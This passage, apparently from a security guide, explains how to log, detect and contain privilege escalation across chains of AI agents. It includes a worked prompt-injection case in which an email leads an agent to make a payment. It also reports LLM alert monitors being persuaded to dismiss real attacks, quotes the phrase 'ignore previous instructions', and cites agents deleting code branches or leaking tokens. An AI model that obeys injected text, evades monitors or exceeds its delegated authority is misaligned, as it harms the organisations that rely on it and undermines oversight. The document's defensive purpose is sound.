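The second step needs a record of O's handover to P, which the gateway can't make if O's request bypasses it. The company has to route such requests through the gateway or have P's software report them.

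If a call arrives with no delegation attached, the gateway must log the delegation as "unknown" rather than leave the field blank. With a blank field, a payment that P makes on a monthly schedule, with no user behind it, looks the same as a payment made for a user whose identifier was lost.

The gateway has to create the identifiers, because an agent that could choose its own could attribute its actions to someone else's job. The gateway should treat labels from an agent only as hints. When a label conflicts with what the gateway observed, the gateway's observation takes precedence, and the gateway can also log the conflict. An identifier that appears with two different users is a sign of forgery.

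The gateway also translates each tool's commands into a few common verbs, mainly read, write, share and invoke, so that one search covers every tool. It applies fixed rules to the command's name and does not read the content.

An insider can still try to hide by splitting the work across several delegations, so that no single one looks alarming. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, someone uses ten delegations to read ten sensitive documents and an eleventh to share them outside the company. A search by person instead of by delegation would find all eleven, and an unusual number of short delegations from one person is suspicious in itself.

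Delegation identifiers are enough for case A but not for case B, where the record would correctly place the payment under Ben's request for a mail summary. A payment made under such a request is odd enough to investigate, but the record would not show that an email prompted it. Surapani and colleagues recommend thinking of two separate graphs, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it went. Delegation identifiers belong to the first graph. To build the second, the company also has to log what the agents read.

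### Testing the usual ways of grouping events

Mishra and Sharad also measured how well an investigator could do without delegation identifiers. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents sharing a million files, with 20 to 500 events per delegation. Between 10% and 40% of users had at least two delegations running at once, and 60% to 80% of events carried a trace number. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each:

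- Parallel reads, in which an agent reads from several tools at once and then writes up the results.
- Several agents, in which agents create sub-agents and pass work to them.
- Trial and error, in which an agent retries failed steps and backtracks.

They compared three ways of grouping the events. B0 groups events by trace number, or by session or task number where there is no trace number. B1 groups events that happen within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or two minutes of each other, whichever works best for the workflow. B2 starts from traces and sessions, then merges groups that are close in time and share a user, agent and tool. B2 is meant to resemble what security teams do with a SIEM today.

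Ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the log, so 1 is the best score. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method puts in the right group. The figures in brackets are for the fifth percentile, meaning 5% of delegations did that badly or worse.

| Workflow | Measure | B0, traces | B1, time | B2, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Median ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
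| | Median recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Several agents | Median ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| | Median recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Trial and error | Median ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| | Median recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text attributes two of them to different methods from the table, 10,856 to B0 and 0.79 to B2, so comparisons between the methods need some caution.

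The clearest finding is about traces. For parallel reads, B0 produced a single grouping that typically contained 6% of a delegation's events, so it was unambiguous but almost completely wrong. This happened because a typical delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces. In trial and error, it was split into 55.

The hybrid method's perfect recall doesn't show that it separates jobs correctly, because recall doesn't fall when a group contains events that belong elsewhere. A method that put the whole log into one group would also score 1. Mishra and Sharad report no measure of wrongly included events, though they say the usual methods do merge overlapping jobs. An investigator using B2 might find every event from Ana's job, mixed with many from others.

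The simulated workflow with several agents, which should have been the most relevant to delegation chains, produced one connected trace for each delegation. It therefore didn't reproduce the broken traces that make real chains hard to follow. Mishra and Sharad call this match between traces and delegations a coincidence.

The paper's own method scores a perfect 1 on both measures, but only "by construction" and only for events that pass through the gateway. In the simulation, 80% of tool calls passed through it, and the settings also included a 5% chance of a call bypassing it. If rebuilding a chain requires records of three calls, and each call has an independent 80% chance of passing through the gateway, all three are recorded only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A company that wants to rebuild whole chains therefore needs nearly full coverage of important systems, such as payments.

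To measure the overhead, Mishra and Sharad ran the same workflows with real tool calls through a small gateway, which produced about 70,000 events. Each event grew from 341 bytes to 588. The gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Searches ran at about the same speed but were simpler to write, needing one to three steps instead of six to fourteen. The extra 247 bytes per event would add about 1 gigabyte a day at the lowest volume in the simulation and almost 250 gigabytes at the highest. Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to rise in production. Both work for Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells a SIEM. Nobody has yet published a test of the method on a company's real logs.

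### Protecting and keeping the records

The agents under investigation should not be able to change the evidence, so each system should send its log entries promptly to a store that no agent's credentials can alter. The gateway can also sign each entry and include in it a digest of the previous entry, which is a short value computed from that entry's contents. If someone later edits or removes an entry in the middle of the log, the digest in the next entry will no longer match. To detect the removal of entries from the end, the company has to keep the latest digest somewhere else.

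None of this helps if the gateway wrote a false entry to begin with. Mishra and Sharad assume that nobody has compromised it.

Log entries can also be incomplete without any tampering. Permiso, an identity security company, compared two exported Google Cloud log entries from the same service and the same command. The entry for a role change had all its details, but the entry for someone switching off audit logging was missing the field that should have held them. A company should therefore test its exports with known events. It should also keep a list of the tools each agent normally uses, because if a tool suddenly stops producing entries, calls may be bypassing the gateway.

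The log with the shortest retention period limits how long a chain can be rebuilt. If the company keeps the payment log for seven years but the orchestrator's log for only thirty days, the record that `del-1` refers to will be gone after a month. The company should choose the retention period based on how long a bad payment might go unnoticed, and apply it to every system in the chain. It also has to keep past role assignments for the same period.

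Privacy is a reason to record less. Google Cloud sometimes removes the caller's email address from log entries, and it leaves out file contents. CloudTrail hides the user name after certain failed sign-ins, because people sometimes type their password in the user name field. Agents make privacy harder to protect, since a prompt may contain anything a user pastes into it. Mishra and Sharad leave prompts and content out of their format.

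In case B, however, the text of an email is the main evidence. A reasonable compromise is to log the message's identifier and a digest of its text, and leave the message in the mail system under that system's access rules. An investigator with permission can then open the message and use the digest to confirm that the text has not changed.

### A minimum record

Mishra and Sharad require seven fields for every event: the time, an event identifier, the delegation identifier, the user, the agent, the tool and the action. The parent delegation, the resource and the outcome are optional, but they should be compulsory for detecting privilege escalation. An investigator needs the parent delegation to trace P's entry back to O, and the outcome to tell a refused payment from a completed one.

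The record also needs to include the reasons for the decision. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends linking each action to the authorisation and policies in force at the time. Besanson (2026) proposes a design for governing agents, *SARC*, in which an auditor should also be able to determine which rules applied to an action, where the system checked them, what the result was and how the system responded.

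Put together, and with two fields added for the content route, the record for case A would look like this:

| Field | Value in case A | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-12-01, 10:00:04 UTC | Gateway |
| Event and request identifiers | `ev-4`, `g-9102` | Gateway |
| Delegation | `del-2`, from O to P | Gateway |
| Parent delegation | `del-1`, from Ana to O | Gateway |
| Originating user | Ana | Identity provider |
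| Last actor and credential | `agent-P`, `t-58c` | Identity provider |
| Tool, action and resource | Payment system, release $48,200 to supplier S-40 | Gateway |
| User's permission at the time | Clerk, may not release payments | Role records |
| Rule and decision | payments-operator, up to $50,000: allow | Payment system |
| Task | Pay supplier S-40 $48,200 | Orchestrator's ordinary code, before any outside text arrives |
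| Outside text read beforehand | None | Orchestrator's ordinary code |
| Outcome | Paid | Payment system |
| Delegation context | Complete | Gateway, which writes "unknown" if any is missing |

The user's permission and the decision conflict, which is enough to identify the caller route. In case B they would agree, but the task would be a summary of the day's mail and the outside-text field would contain the identifier of the supplier's message. In case C the task would be the payment itself. The outside-text field gives the investigator a list of messages to open, but it cannot prove that a message caused an action, since an agent may read fifty messages and ignore them all.

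## Writing and testing detection rules

When every action has a record like that, a detection rule can compare fields rather than infer which events belong together. Its conditions resemble those of a blocking policy, but it runs after the action, so it can wait for late log entries and pass doubtful cases to a person.

### Six rules

The caller rule compares what an agent did with what the originating user was allowed to do:

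```
alert if  the user lacked permission for (action, resource) at that time
     and  the outcome is not "denied"
     and  (action, resource) is not on the last actor's own-work list
```

This rule catches the caller route. It needs the user, last actor, action, resource and outcome, plus past role assignments. The own-work list holds what a service does under its own authority, such as P's lookup in the fraud list. Without the own-work list, that lookup would raise an alert on every payment. If an administrator adds "release payment" to the own-work list to reduce alerts, the rule will no longer raise one for case A. Late role data can also cause false alarms. For example, if Ana becomes a treasurer in the morning but the role records don't update until that night, the rule can flag what she does as treasurer that day.

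The scope rule looks for authority that widens at a handover:

```
for each delegation that has a parent:
    alert if  its scope includes a permission outside the parent's scope
```

The rule should compare both scopes as they were at the handover, because the parent's may have changed since. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for signed agent permissions, makes the same comparison against a snapshot of the parent's limits. The rule catches sub-agents with too much authority, and can do so before they use it. In an example from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a sub-agent that should only analyse a document tries to write to the user's mailbox. The caller rule would miss this, because users are allowed to write to their own mailboxes.

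False alarms occur when two systems use different names for the same permission, such as `read` and `mail.read`. For a standing agent like P, the rule should use the scope of the token P obtained for this task, because P's full role nearly always grants more permissions than its caller's role.

The chain rule checks the record of the delegation itself:

```
alert if  the delegation context is "unknown" or the user field is blank
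      or  a parent delegation is missing from the log
      or  an agent in the chain is not in the company's register
      or  the register does not let this agent delegate to that one
      or  someone revoked a delegation in the chain before the action
```

The last two conditions follow *AGENTCAP*, which requires an explicit rule for each pair of agent types and checks every link for revocation. The detection rule catches stolen tokens used outside any task and calls that bypassed the gateway. It needs the delegation fields, the agent register and the revocation records. False alarms are likely after a software release, when new agents start work before anyone registers them. Scheduled payments have no user, so each schedule needs a delegation with a named owner. A parent record that arrives thirty seconds late looks the same as a missing one, so the rule should wait a few minutes before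 raising an alert.

The first-write rule looks for a task that starts by reading and then changes something:

```
alert if  every earlier event under this delegation or its children was a read
     and  this event changes something or shares it outside the company
     and  nobody approved the change beforehand
```

This rule suits the content route, and it needs the delegation, the order of actions, the destination and any approvals. Many legitimate tasks read first and write later, so it is best to limit the rule to payments, permission changes and external shares. A gateway that uses Mishra and Sharad's common verbs could reasonably label a payment "invoke", and a rule that looked only for writes and shares would then miss the $48,200 payment.

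The task rule compares the action with what the user approved:

```
alert if  the task does not allow this action
      or  the task does not allow this target (payee, recipient, file)
      or  the action breaks a limit, such as an amount or a number of uses
```

*AgentTracer* (2026) lists these as the three typical ways that injected text pulls an agent away from its task. The rule needs a task record that software locks before any outside text arrives. Such a record can be very exact. In *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026), for example, a support agent may send an email only after an employee approves it. A digest ties each approval to the employee, the task, the ticket and the email's exact contents, including the recipients, and the system checks all of these before sending the email.

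Vague requests, such as "sort out this supplier", cause false alarms. So do supporting steps that nobody listed, such as searching a folder for a missing file. *AgentTracer* uses reusable templates to allow these steps without widening the task.

The source rule looks at where the instruction came from:

```
alert if  the action changes something
     and  its instruction, or a sensitive value such as the payee, came from outside text
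     and  the user did not tell the agent to take it from there
```

This also catches the content route, but a list of the messages an agent has read is too broad for that route because almost every task would match. The system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) shortens the list by giving a model each tool output but not the user's request. If the output alone can prompt a particular tool call, the system records it as a possible origin of that call and keeps the record through later steps. A company's own database can also contain outside text. Stevens points out that customers fill in the free-text columns of an orders table.

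Even a good record of influence produces false alarms. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined 29 legitimate privileged decisions. The user's side of the evidence was dominant in 75% of the relevant cases when the user had supplied the value that the action needed, but in only 16.7% when the agent had to get the value from a tool. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising, since people delegate work partly to avoid looking things up. These false alarms are why the source rule needs its third condition.

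### The rules on cases A, B and C

The table assumes that O received all of Ben's permissions, that the records are complete, and that the payment was the first action in cases A and C.

| Rule | Field that decides | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | User's permission at the time | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Scope | Parent's scope | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Chain | Delegation context | No alert | No alert | No alert |
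| First-write | Earlier actions | No alert | Alert | No alert |
| Task | Approved task | No alert | Alert | No alert |
| Source | Origin of the instruction | No alert | Alert | No alert |

If O had received only the right to read and summarise mail, the scope rule would also raise an alert in case B. The task rule raises no alert in case A because the payment matches Ana's request. A security team that investigated only when the caller rule and the task rule both raised an alert would miss both escalations.

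The first-write rule separates case B from case C only because case C involves no reading. If Ben instead asks O to find the supplier's invoice in his mail and pay it, O reads a message before P pays, as in case B, and the rule raises an alert on both. The two logs then have the same user, permissions, agents, scopes, amount and order of actions, so no rule that uses only those fields can tell the cases apart.

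*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes the same limit in software that looks for unapproved agents on company computers. Its test includes a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that runs the same script as an agent and connects to the network in the same pattern. Rules based on behaviour alone flag both or neither. The two differ only in the remote service they contact, so a detector has to check that service to tell them apart. Cases B and C differ in what Ben approved and in who gave the instruction to pay, so a detector needs a record of at least one of those.

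For payments, it is better to have both a task record and a record of where the payment details came from. If Ben asks O to pay an invoice and someone has tampered with its account number, the payment may still fit the approved task. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) states that, for high-risk actions, a reliable task record can stop an injected action outside the request, but altered details inside an approved action require a record of their source.

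### The drift rule

Mishra and Sharad propose a broader version of the first-write rule. It looks for any important widening in what a delegation touches, and it uses no prompts or file contents:

```
Env(d) = the set of (tool class, action, resource class, sensitivity)
         for every event under delegation d or its descendants
Env0   = the same set, from the early events only

alert if  Env(d) contains a high-impact entry that is not in Env0
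     and  nobody has approved wider authority
```

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads a sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database. These actions set the baseline. It then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a broad chat channel. The pay table is a new class of resource, and the post is the first time the agent shares data. Nobody approved either action, so the rule raises an alert.

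In case B, the baseline is reading mail and the payment adds a high-impact entry, so the rule correctly raises an alert. If Ben asks O to pay an invoice from his mail, the baseline and the new entry are the same as in case B. The rule raises an alert because Ben gives no second approval, but this is a false alarm because he gave his approval at the start. The company can fix this by adding whatever the user approved at the start to `Env0`, but the rule then depends on the task record, as the task rule does.

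The published sketch doesn't define "early", so a payment among an agent's first few steps could become part of the baseline. It also checks for an approval after the set has grown, so a later sign-off could cancel the alert. A working version should require approval before the action.

Mishra and Sharad present drift as a reason to review a task and say that it does not detect injection. They did not measure its detection rate or false-alarm rate. One of their ready-made queries searches for a burst of refused calls followed by a success under the same delegation, which none of the six rules covers.

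### How many false alarms a company can afford

Suppose the invented company has 20,000 delegations a day, two of them are real escalations, and its rules detect 90% of escalations. On average, the rules find 1.8 a day. The other 19,998 delegations are legitimate, and each has some chance of raising a false alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are real:

```
precision = 1.8 / (1.8 + 19,998 × false-alarm rate)
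```

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 200 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 20 | 8% |
| 0.01% | About 2 | 47% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, finding both escalations every day would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. *Detecting Shadow AI* puts the time an analyst spends on a false alarm at a few minutes. At five minutes each, 200 false alarms would take almost 17 hours a day. A false alarm does more harm if it also stops someone's work.

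Running the noisier rules on fewer events helps much more. If 500 of the 20,000 delegations involve a payment, and both escalations are among them, running a rule with a 1% false-alarm rate on only those 500 produces five false alerts a day and a precision of about 27%.

### Rules, baselines and language models

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares detectors by the share of attacks they find while raising no more than ten false alarms a day, because analysts can read only a limited number of alerts. The test simulated a 200-person company modelled on Google's published infrastructure.

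Fixed rules, tuned with exceptions for normal activity, found 52% of attacks within that limit. Behavioural baselines, which learn what is normal for each person, device and service and flag departures from it, found 7%. A combination of the two that also followed links between accounts, devices and services found 71%. For attacks that crossed several systems, ignoring those links cut detection from 81% to 62%. This is good evidence for joining records across systems, although Canale's links show which identities occur together, not who delegated to whom.

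Baselines are also a poor fit for the running example. P pays suppliers every day, so one more payment is normal for P in all three cases. A baseline might flag Ana because she has never caused a payment before, but it would then also flag a treasurer in her first week. Fixed rules, on the other hand, can miss attacks they weren't tuned to detect. Their detection rate fell from 85% to 22% on attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules.

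A language model that reads the transcript can compare the request with the actions, so it could catch case B without a rule written for it. But the transcript also contains the attacker's text, which can mislead the model. In Canale's tests, direct commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but plausible cover stories often did, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugger for an urgent fix. An attacker with eight attempts got Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to dismiss 56% of the attacks it had otherwise kept, and an attacker with four attempts got Gemini 4 to dismiss 17%.

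Models that filter alerts also tend to remove real attacks. Canale's model removed about 90% of the false alarms it reviewed, along with 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stage had detected. In *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitor for multi-agent systems, a similar filter cut the false-alarm rate by about 60% but misclassified deliberate manipulation as ordinary model error.

Canale got better results by sending the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and letting the model close other alerts only when it was confident. With this setup, Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision in three simulated runs, but missed four of 23 in three new runs. For the invented company, this would mean letting a model help rank alerts from the first-write and source rules but never letting it close an alert from the caller rule.

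### Tests on agent activity

None of the evaluations below measured how well a detector finds privilege escalation across delegation chains in a real company's logs. *ChainWatch* (2026), a design for detecting multi-step attacks, relied on worked scenarios because no existing benchmark included labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack.

The closest work is from Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that had run there for more than ten months and handled over 10,000 agent sessions a day. The detector collects the prompts, reasoning and tool calls that coding assistants store on employees' laptops. One model screens each session, and a second model with access to the tools' source code and company policies investigates the suspicious ones. These are real enterprise logs, but they cover sessions on individual laptops, not handovers between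 standing agents like O and P.

Anthropic uses a model to check the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent, before they run. The company's internal incident log includes a case where an agent deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another where an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The task rule would apply in the same way to these cases, even though no attacker was involved. The blog gu-log (2026) summarised the company's test results.

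Other tests used artificial activity. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on agents that worked together on generated escape-room puzzles. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) tested a control similar to the source rule. This control records where each value in a tool call came from and learns the patterns of legitimate runs. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared rules, a baseline and language models on logs from individual computers.

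| Test | Data | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, production | Real sessions at Uber | No rate given | 49% of alerts |
| Li and colleagues, benchmark | 302 tasks | 28 of 42 attacks | 0 of 260 tasks |
| Anthropic, complete check | Real tool calls and real unwanted actions | 83% of 52 unwanted actions | 0.4% of 10,000 calls |
| Sequeira and colleagues | Public benchmarks | 94.3% of successful injections | 4.9% of legitimate runs |
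| *From Noise to Signal*, best language model | 75 staged scenarios | 45 of 51 anomalies | 2 of 24 normal scenarios |
| *From Noise to Signal*, fixed rules | The same scenarios | 16 of 51 anomalies | 1 of 24 normal scenarios |

Ma and colleagues report a different measure, the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty action above a random correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. Language models that had seen no examples scored 0.54 to 0.60, the best method trained only on normal actions scored 0.70, and the best method trained on labelled errors scored 0.88. Few companies will have enough labelled escalations to train a detector on labelled errors. The faulty actions in this study were mistakes in puzzles, and attacks may be easier or harder to detect.

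In production at Uber, analysts judged 34% of alerts to be real threats and another 17% to be accurate but harmless, mostly the work of the company's own security testers. These figures look very good beside the base-rate table, but the most common real finding was an exposed password or key, which occurs much more often than escalation. On the benchmark, the detector caught only one of the five attacks that involved abuse of permissions.

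The detector raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 260 legitimate tasks, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. A detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 1% would have about a 7% chance of raising none in 260 legitimate tasks, and at 20,000 delegations a day it would produce about 200 false alerts daily. The three rival detectors raised false alarms on 11.5% to 15.3% of the benchmark's legitimate tasks.

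Anthropic's 0.4% false alarm rate is per tool call. If errors are independent, a task with 20 calls has about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm. The first stage of Anthropic's check missed 6.6% of the unwanted actions but raised false alarms on 8.5% of calls. The complete check again traded fewer false alarms for more missed cases, lowering false alarms to 0.4% but missing 17% of the unwanted actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the check matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers.

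The invented company would get about 980 false alerts a day at the false-alarm rate that Sequeira and colleagues report. Their method also relies on the agent to report where each value came from, and it leaves out ambiguous requests such as "pay the bill" when there are several bills.

Based on these numbers, fixed rules on identity and scope are the better choice for the caller route, where the company already has the facts it needs to decide. For the content route, a language model or a record of sources can add something that fixed rules lack, but at the published false-alarm rates, either should be used only for the most damaging actions.

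### A staged test

Goli (2026) warns in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that "A logging standard does not prove the relevant trajectory was captured." The company can check whether its logs capture the trajectory by staging cases A, B and C with a payment tool that records requests without moving money.

1. Write down which alerts each case should raise, before running anything.
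2. Run the three cases at the same time, among ordinary traffic, so that the rules have to separate overlapping jobs. If the model ignores the planted email in case B, submit its request to P by hand and leave the message in the log.
3. Record which alerts appear and how long each takes. Fix any that are missing, and any that appear in case C.
4. Save the events. Replay them in a test copy of the SIEM with one log source removed, then restore it and remove the next. Replaying matters because agents may take different steps on a second run.
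5. Record which alerts survive each removal.

For the six rules, the results should look like this:

| Source removed | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Caller, scope | First-write, task, source | None |
| Identity provider | Chain | Chain, first-write, task, source | Chain |
| Role records | Scope | First-write, task, source | None |
| Orchestrator | Caller, scope | First-write | None |
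| Gateway | Chain | Chain | Chain |
| Payment system | Caller, scope | First-write, task, source | None |

If the chain rule raises an alert on all three cases, the alerts show that a log is missing but don't identify the escalation. Without the identity provider's log, the caller rule has no user to check. The orchestrator's log also contains Ana's name, so the company could use it as a backup. Without the payment system's log, the rules still raise alerts, but nobody can confirm that the money moved.

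In many query languages, a blank outcome field doesn't match the condition "not denied", so the caller rule would stop working without an error message. The rules should treat a blank outcome as a possible success.

Canale ran a similar test by removing whole layers of logs. Detection fell from 72% to 28% without the logs of running programs, but did not measurably change without the monitoring and tracing logs, which made up 14% of the volume. A company can use such results to decide which logs to protect first.

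Someone who did not write the rules should then stage a few new attack variants, such as a different payee or an instruction hidden in a database field. Results on familiar attacks can be a poor guide to results on new ones, as Canale's drop from 85% to 22% shows.

The company can measure false alarms well using ordinary traffic. To support a rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence, it needs about 30,000 legitimate delegations without a false alert, which is a day and a half of its traffic. The detection rate is harder to establish because the company has to stage each escalation. If it stages ten and detects them all, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at the same confidence level. To support a rate of 90%, it would have to stage 29 and detect them all.

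## Investigating and containing an incident

Suppose the first-write rule raises an alert on a $48,200 payment by P, in a job that Ben started. It could be case B, where a stranger's email prompted the payment, or Ben could have asked O to pay an invoice from his mail. Someone should ask the bank to hold the money before working out which it was, because the payment gets harder to recall with time.

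| Step | With ordinary logs | What a recorded chain adds |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Copy the state of every agent that ran around that time | Shows which agents and messages to copy first |
| Work back | Match entries by time, amount and payee | Leads from the payment to the user without guesswork |
| List what else happened | Search by agent and time, then sort out other people's jobs by hand | Lists every recorded event in the affected job |
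| Contain | Disable an agent or a user | Lets the company stop one job |
| Restore | Review everything the agent did in that period | Narrows the review to the affected jobs |
| Correct the policy | Replay the last request | Replays it with the user, task and sources attached |

### Evidence that disappears first

The company can block O's tool calls at the gateway, pause the program, copy its state and only then stop it. Shutting O down immediately could erase its prompt, the tool outputs it has read and its pending calls, which may exist only in the running program. Leaving O running is also dangerous if it is still following a hostile instruction.

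The investigator should copy the most short-lived evidence first:

1. **Prompts and tool outputs**, which may vanish when the job ends.
2. **Agent memory**, which the next job may overwrite.
3. **Token-exchange records** from the authorisation server, which provide evidence of handovers that doesn't come from the agents themselves.
4. **The messages O read**, taken from the mail system with their full headers, before anyone deletes them.
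5. **Logs, role assignments and agent settings** as they stood at the time of the payment.

The case file should contain token identifiers, not the tokens themselves, since anyone who opened the file could use a live bearer token. It should also contain the original text of each message. An agent can help summarise the messages, but it should have no tools, because the email that misled O could mislead it too. Asking O why it made the payment is not much use, because its answer is newly generated text that may have little to do with what happened at the time.

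### From the payment back to Ben

1. Confirm with the bank that the money moved, and to which account.
2. Match the payment to the gateway's entry by request number, and note the credential.
3. Find out which agent asked P to pay. A recorded chain gives the parent delegation. Without one, search P's incoming messages for the amount and payee, and if two jobs fit, keep both open.
4. Follow the handovers back to a person, then check that person's sign-in and permissions at the time.
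5. Read the task as the person typed it. Then search the messages O had read for the payee, the account number and the amount.

In case A, the investigator can reach a conclusion at the fourth step, because Ana had no right to pay. In case B, the investigator finds no problem with Ben until the fifth step, which shows that the task was a summary and that one of the messages contains the account number. Without a reliable task record, the investigator may have to rely on Ben's memory, and Ben has a reason to deny requesting a payment that went wrong.

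A rerun can help show whether the email caused the payment, which a matching account number doesn't prove. The investigator could run the saved job 20 times with the email and 20 times without it, in a test copy where the payment tool only records requests. If O requested the payment in 17 runs with the email and in none without it, the email very likely caused the original payment. The evidence would be weaker if the company had updated the model since the incident.

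### What else the job touched

The search should start from Ben's grant to O, even though the alert was about P. Anything O or its sub-agents did under that grant after O read the email is suspect. A search of only the handover to P would find the payment but miss an instruction to M to forward Ben's mailbox to an outsider. With ordinary logs, the investigator has to review everything O did for anyone in that period.

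Some of the damage may lie outside the job altogether:

- Other jobs may have read the same email. A search for its message identifier will find them if the company logs what agents read.
- O may have saved part of the email in memory and used it in a later job.
- The agents may have read or sent passwords and keys, which an attacker can use without any agent.

### The Drift theft

Passwords and keys were the main target in the theft of Drift tokens in August 2025. Drift, an AI chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft, connects to customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens used for these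 connections.

From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers then searched the data for credentials to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, 2025), but fewer may have lost data.

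The attackers' requests used the credentials of an application that each customer had deliberately connected, so they needed no flaw in Salesforce and the identity in the log looked normal. The better clues were the user-agent strings, connections from the anonymity network Tor, and the queries. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but this did not affect the logs. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to review the activity of the user account Drift connected through and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attackers had run.

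On 20 August, two days after the last theft Google had dated, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the application but did not mention stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). A customer could have followed the instructions and still had no reason to check for stolen data. Google published its warning on 26 August and widened it two days later, after finding that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

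The internet services company Cloudflare was one of the affected customers. The attackers had access to its Salesforce data from 12 to 17 August, but the company learned of this only in the week before its announcement of 2 September, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). Cloudflare searched the stolen data, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. Revoking Drift's tokens would not have disabled these 104, so an investigator should search whatever an agent read for working credentials.

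### Choosing what to stop

| Choice | What it stops | What it misses | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable P | New payments through P | O, M and any other sub-agents | Everyone's payments through P |
| Revoke Ben's grant to his agents | New agent work for Ben | Tokens already issued, and other users' jobs that read the email | All of Ben's work with agents |
| Revoke one delegation and its descendants | The affected job | Other jobs that read the email, and any stolen credentials | One job |
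| Quarantine the email | Further jobs reading it | Jobs that have already read it, and copies in memory | Access to what may be a real invoice |

In case B, the best combination is to quarantine the email and revoke the affected delegation and its descendants. In case A, revoking the delegation achieves little because Ana or any other clerk can ask again. The company has to make P refuse requests from users who aren't allowed to make payments, and if it can't do so quickly, it should disable P until it can.

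Without a recorded chain, the company can't stop just the affected job and has to stop either P or Ben. If 500 jobs a day involve a payment, disabling P for half a day delays about 250 of them. When nobody knows how many jobs read the email, disabling P is still better than leaving it running, because most suppliers can wait an afternoon and a fraudulent payment may be impossible to recover.

None of these choices cancels a payment that P has already scheduled. The payment system may check P's authority only when it accepts the instruction, so someone has to look through the queue.

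### A revoked token that leads to another payment

Because exchanged tokens are not linked, revoking O's may leave P's valid. Suppose the company issues tokens that last an hour:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The authorisation server issues O a token for Ben's job, valid until 11:00 |
| 10:40 | P obtains a payment token through an exchange that began with O's, valid until 11:40 |
| 10:45 | An investigator revokes O's token |
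| 10:46 | O requests another exchange, and the server refuses |
| 10:50 | P presents its payment token, and the gateway forwards a second payment |
| 11:40 | P's token expires |

The gateway in this example doesn't check with the authorisation server for revoked tokens, so P can keep making payments for 55 minutes after the investigator appears to have ended the job. If the server never issued a token that expired later than the one it came from, P's token would expire at 11:00 and the gap would be 15 minutes. With five-minute tokens, the gap would be at most five minutes.

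To close the gap sooner, the gateway can check each token with the server before it forwards a request. This works only if the server has also marked P's token as revoked, which requires a record that P's token came from O's. The gateway can instead keep a list of revoked delegations and refuse any request whose delegation, or any parent of it, is on the list. Both methods add work to every payment, and if the gateway stores the results for a minute, revocation can take a minute to work.

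Refresh tokens can make the gap much longer. An agent uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again, so revoking only the current access token may stop it for just a few seconds. So it mattered that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds.

### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Stopping O ends only that program. Its sub-agents may be separate programs with their own tokens and instructions, and they will continue unless someone built them to check that O is still running. A task waiting in a queue can even start after O has stopped.

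The company should begin the shutdown by blocking new delegations from O. It can then revoke the existing ones, stop the sub-agents, empty the queue and finally stop O. If it stops the sub-agents first, O may treat this as a failure and create replacements. Stopping O first leaves the sub-agents running unsupervised. Any log entry under the same delegation after the shutdown means that something is still running.

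An investigator can list the descendants directly from a recorded chain, but with ordinary logs has to get the list from whatever software started the agents, and that list may leave out sub-agents created by other sub-agents. A lease would help with both problems, because each sub-agent's authority would expire after, say, a minute unless O renewed it. A crash in O would then also stop legitimate work, so leases suit payments better than long reports.

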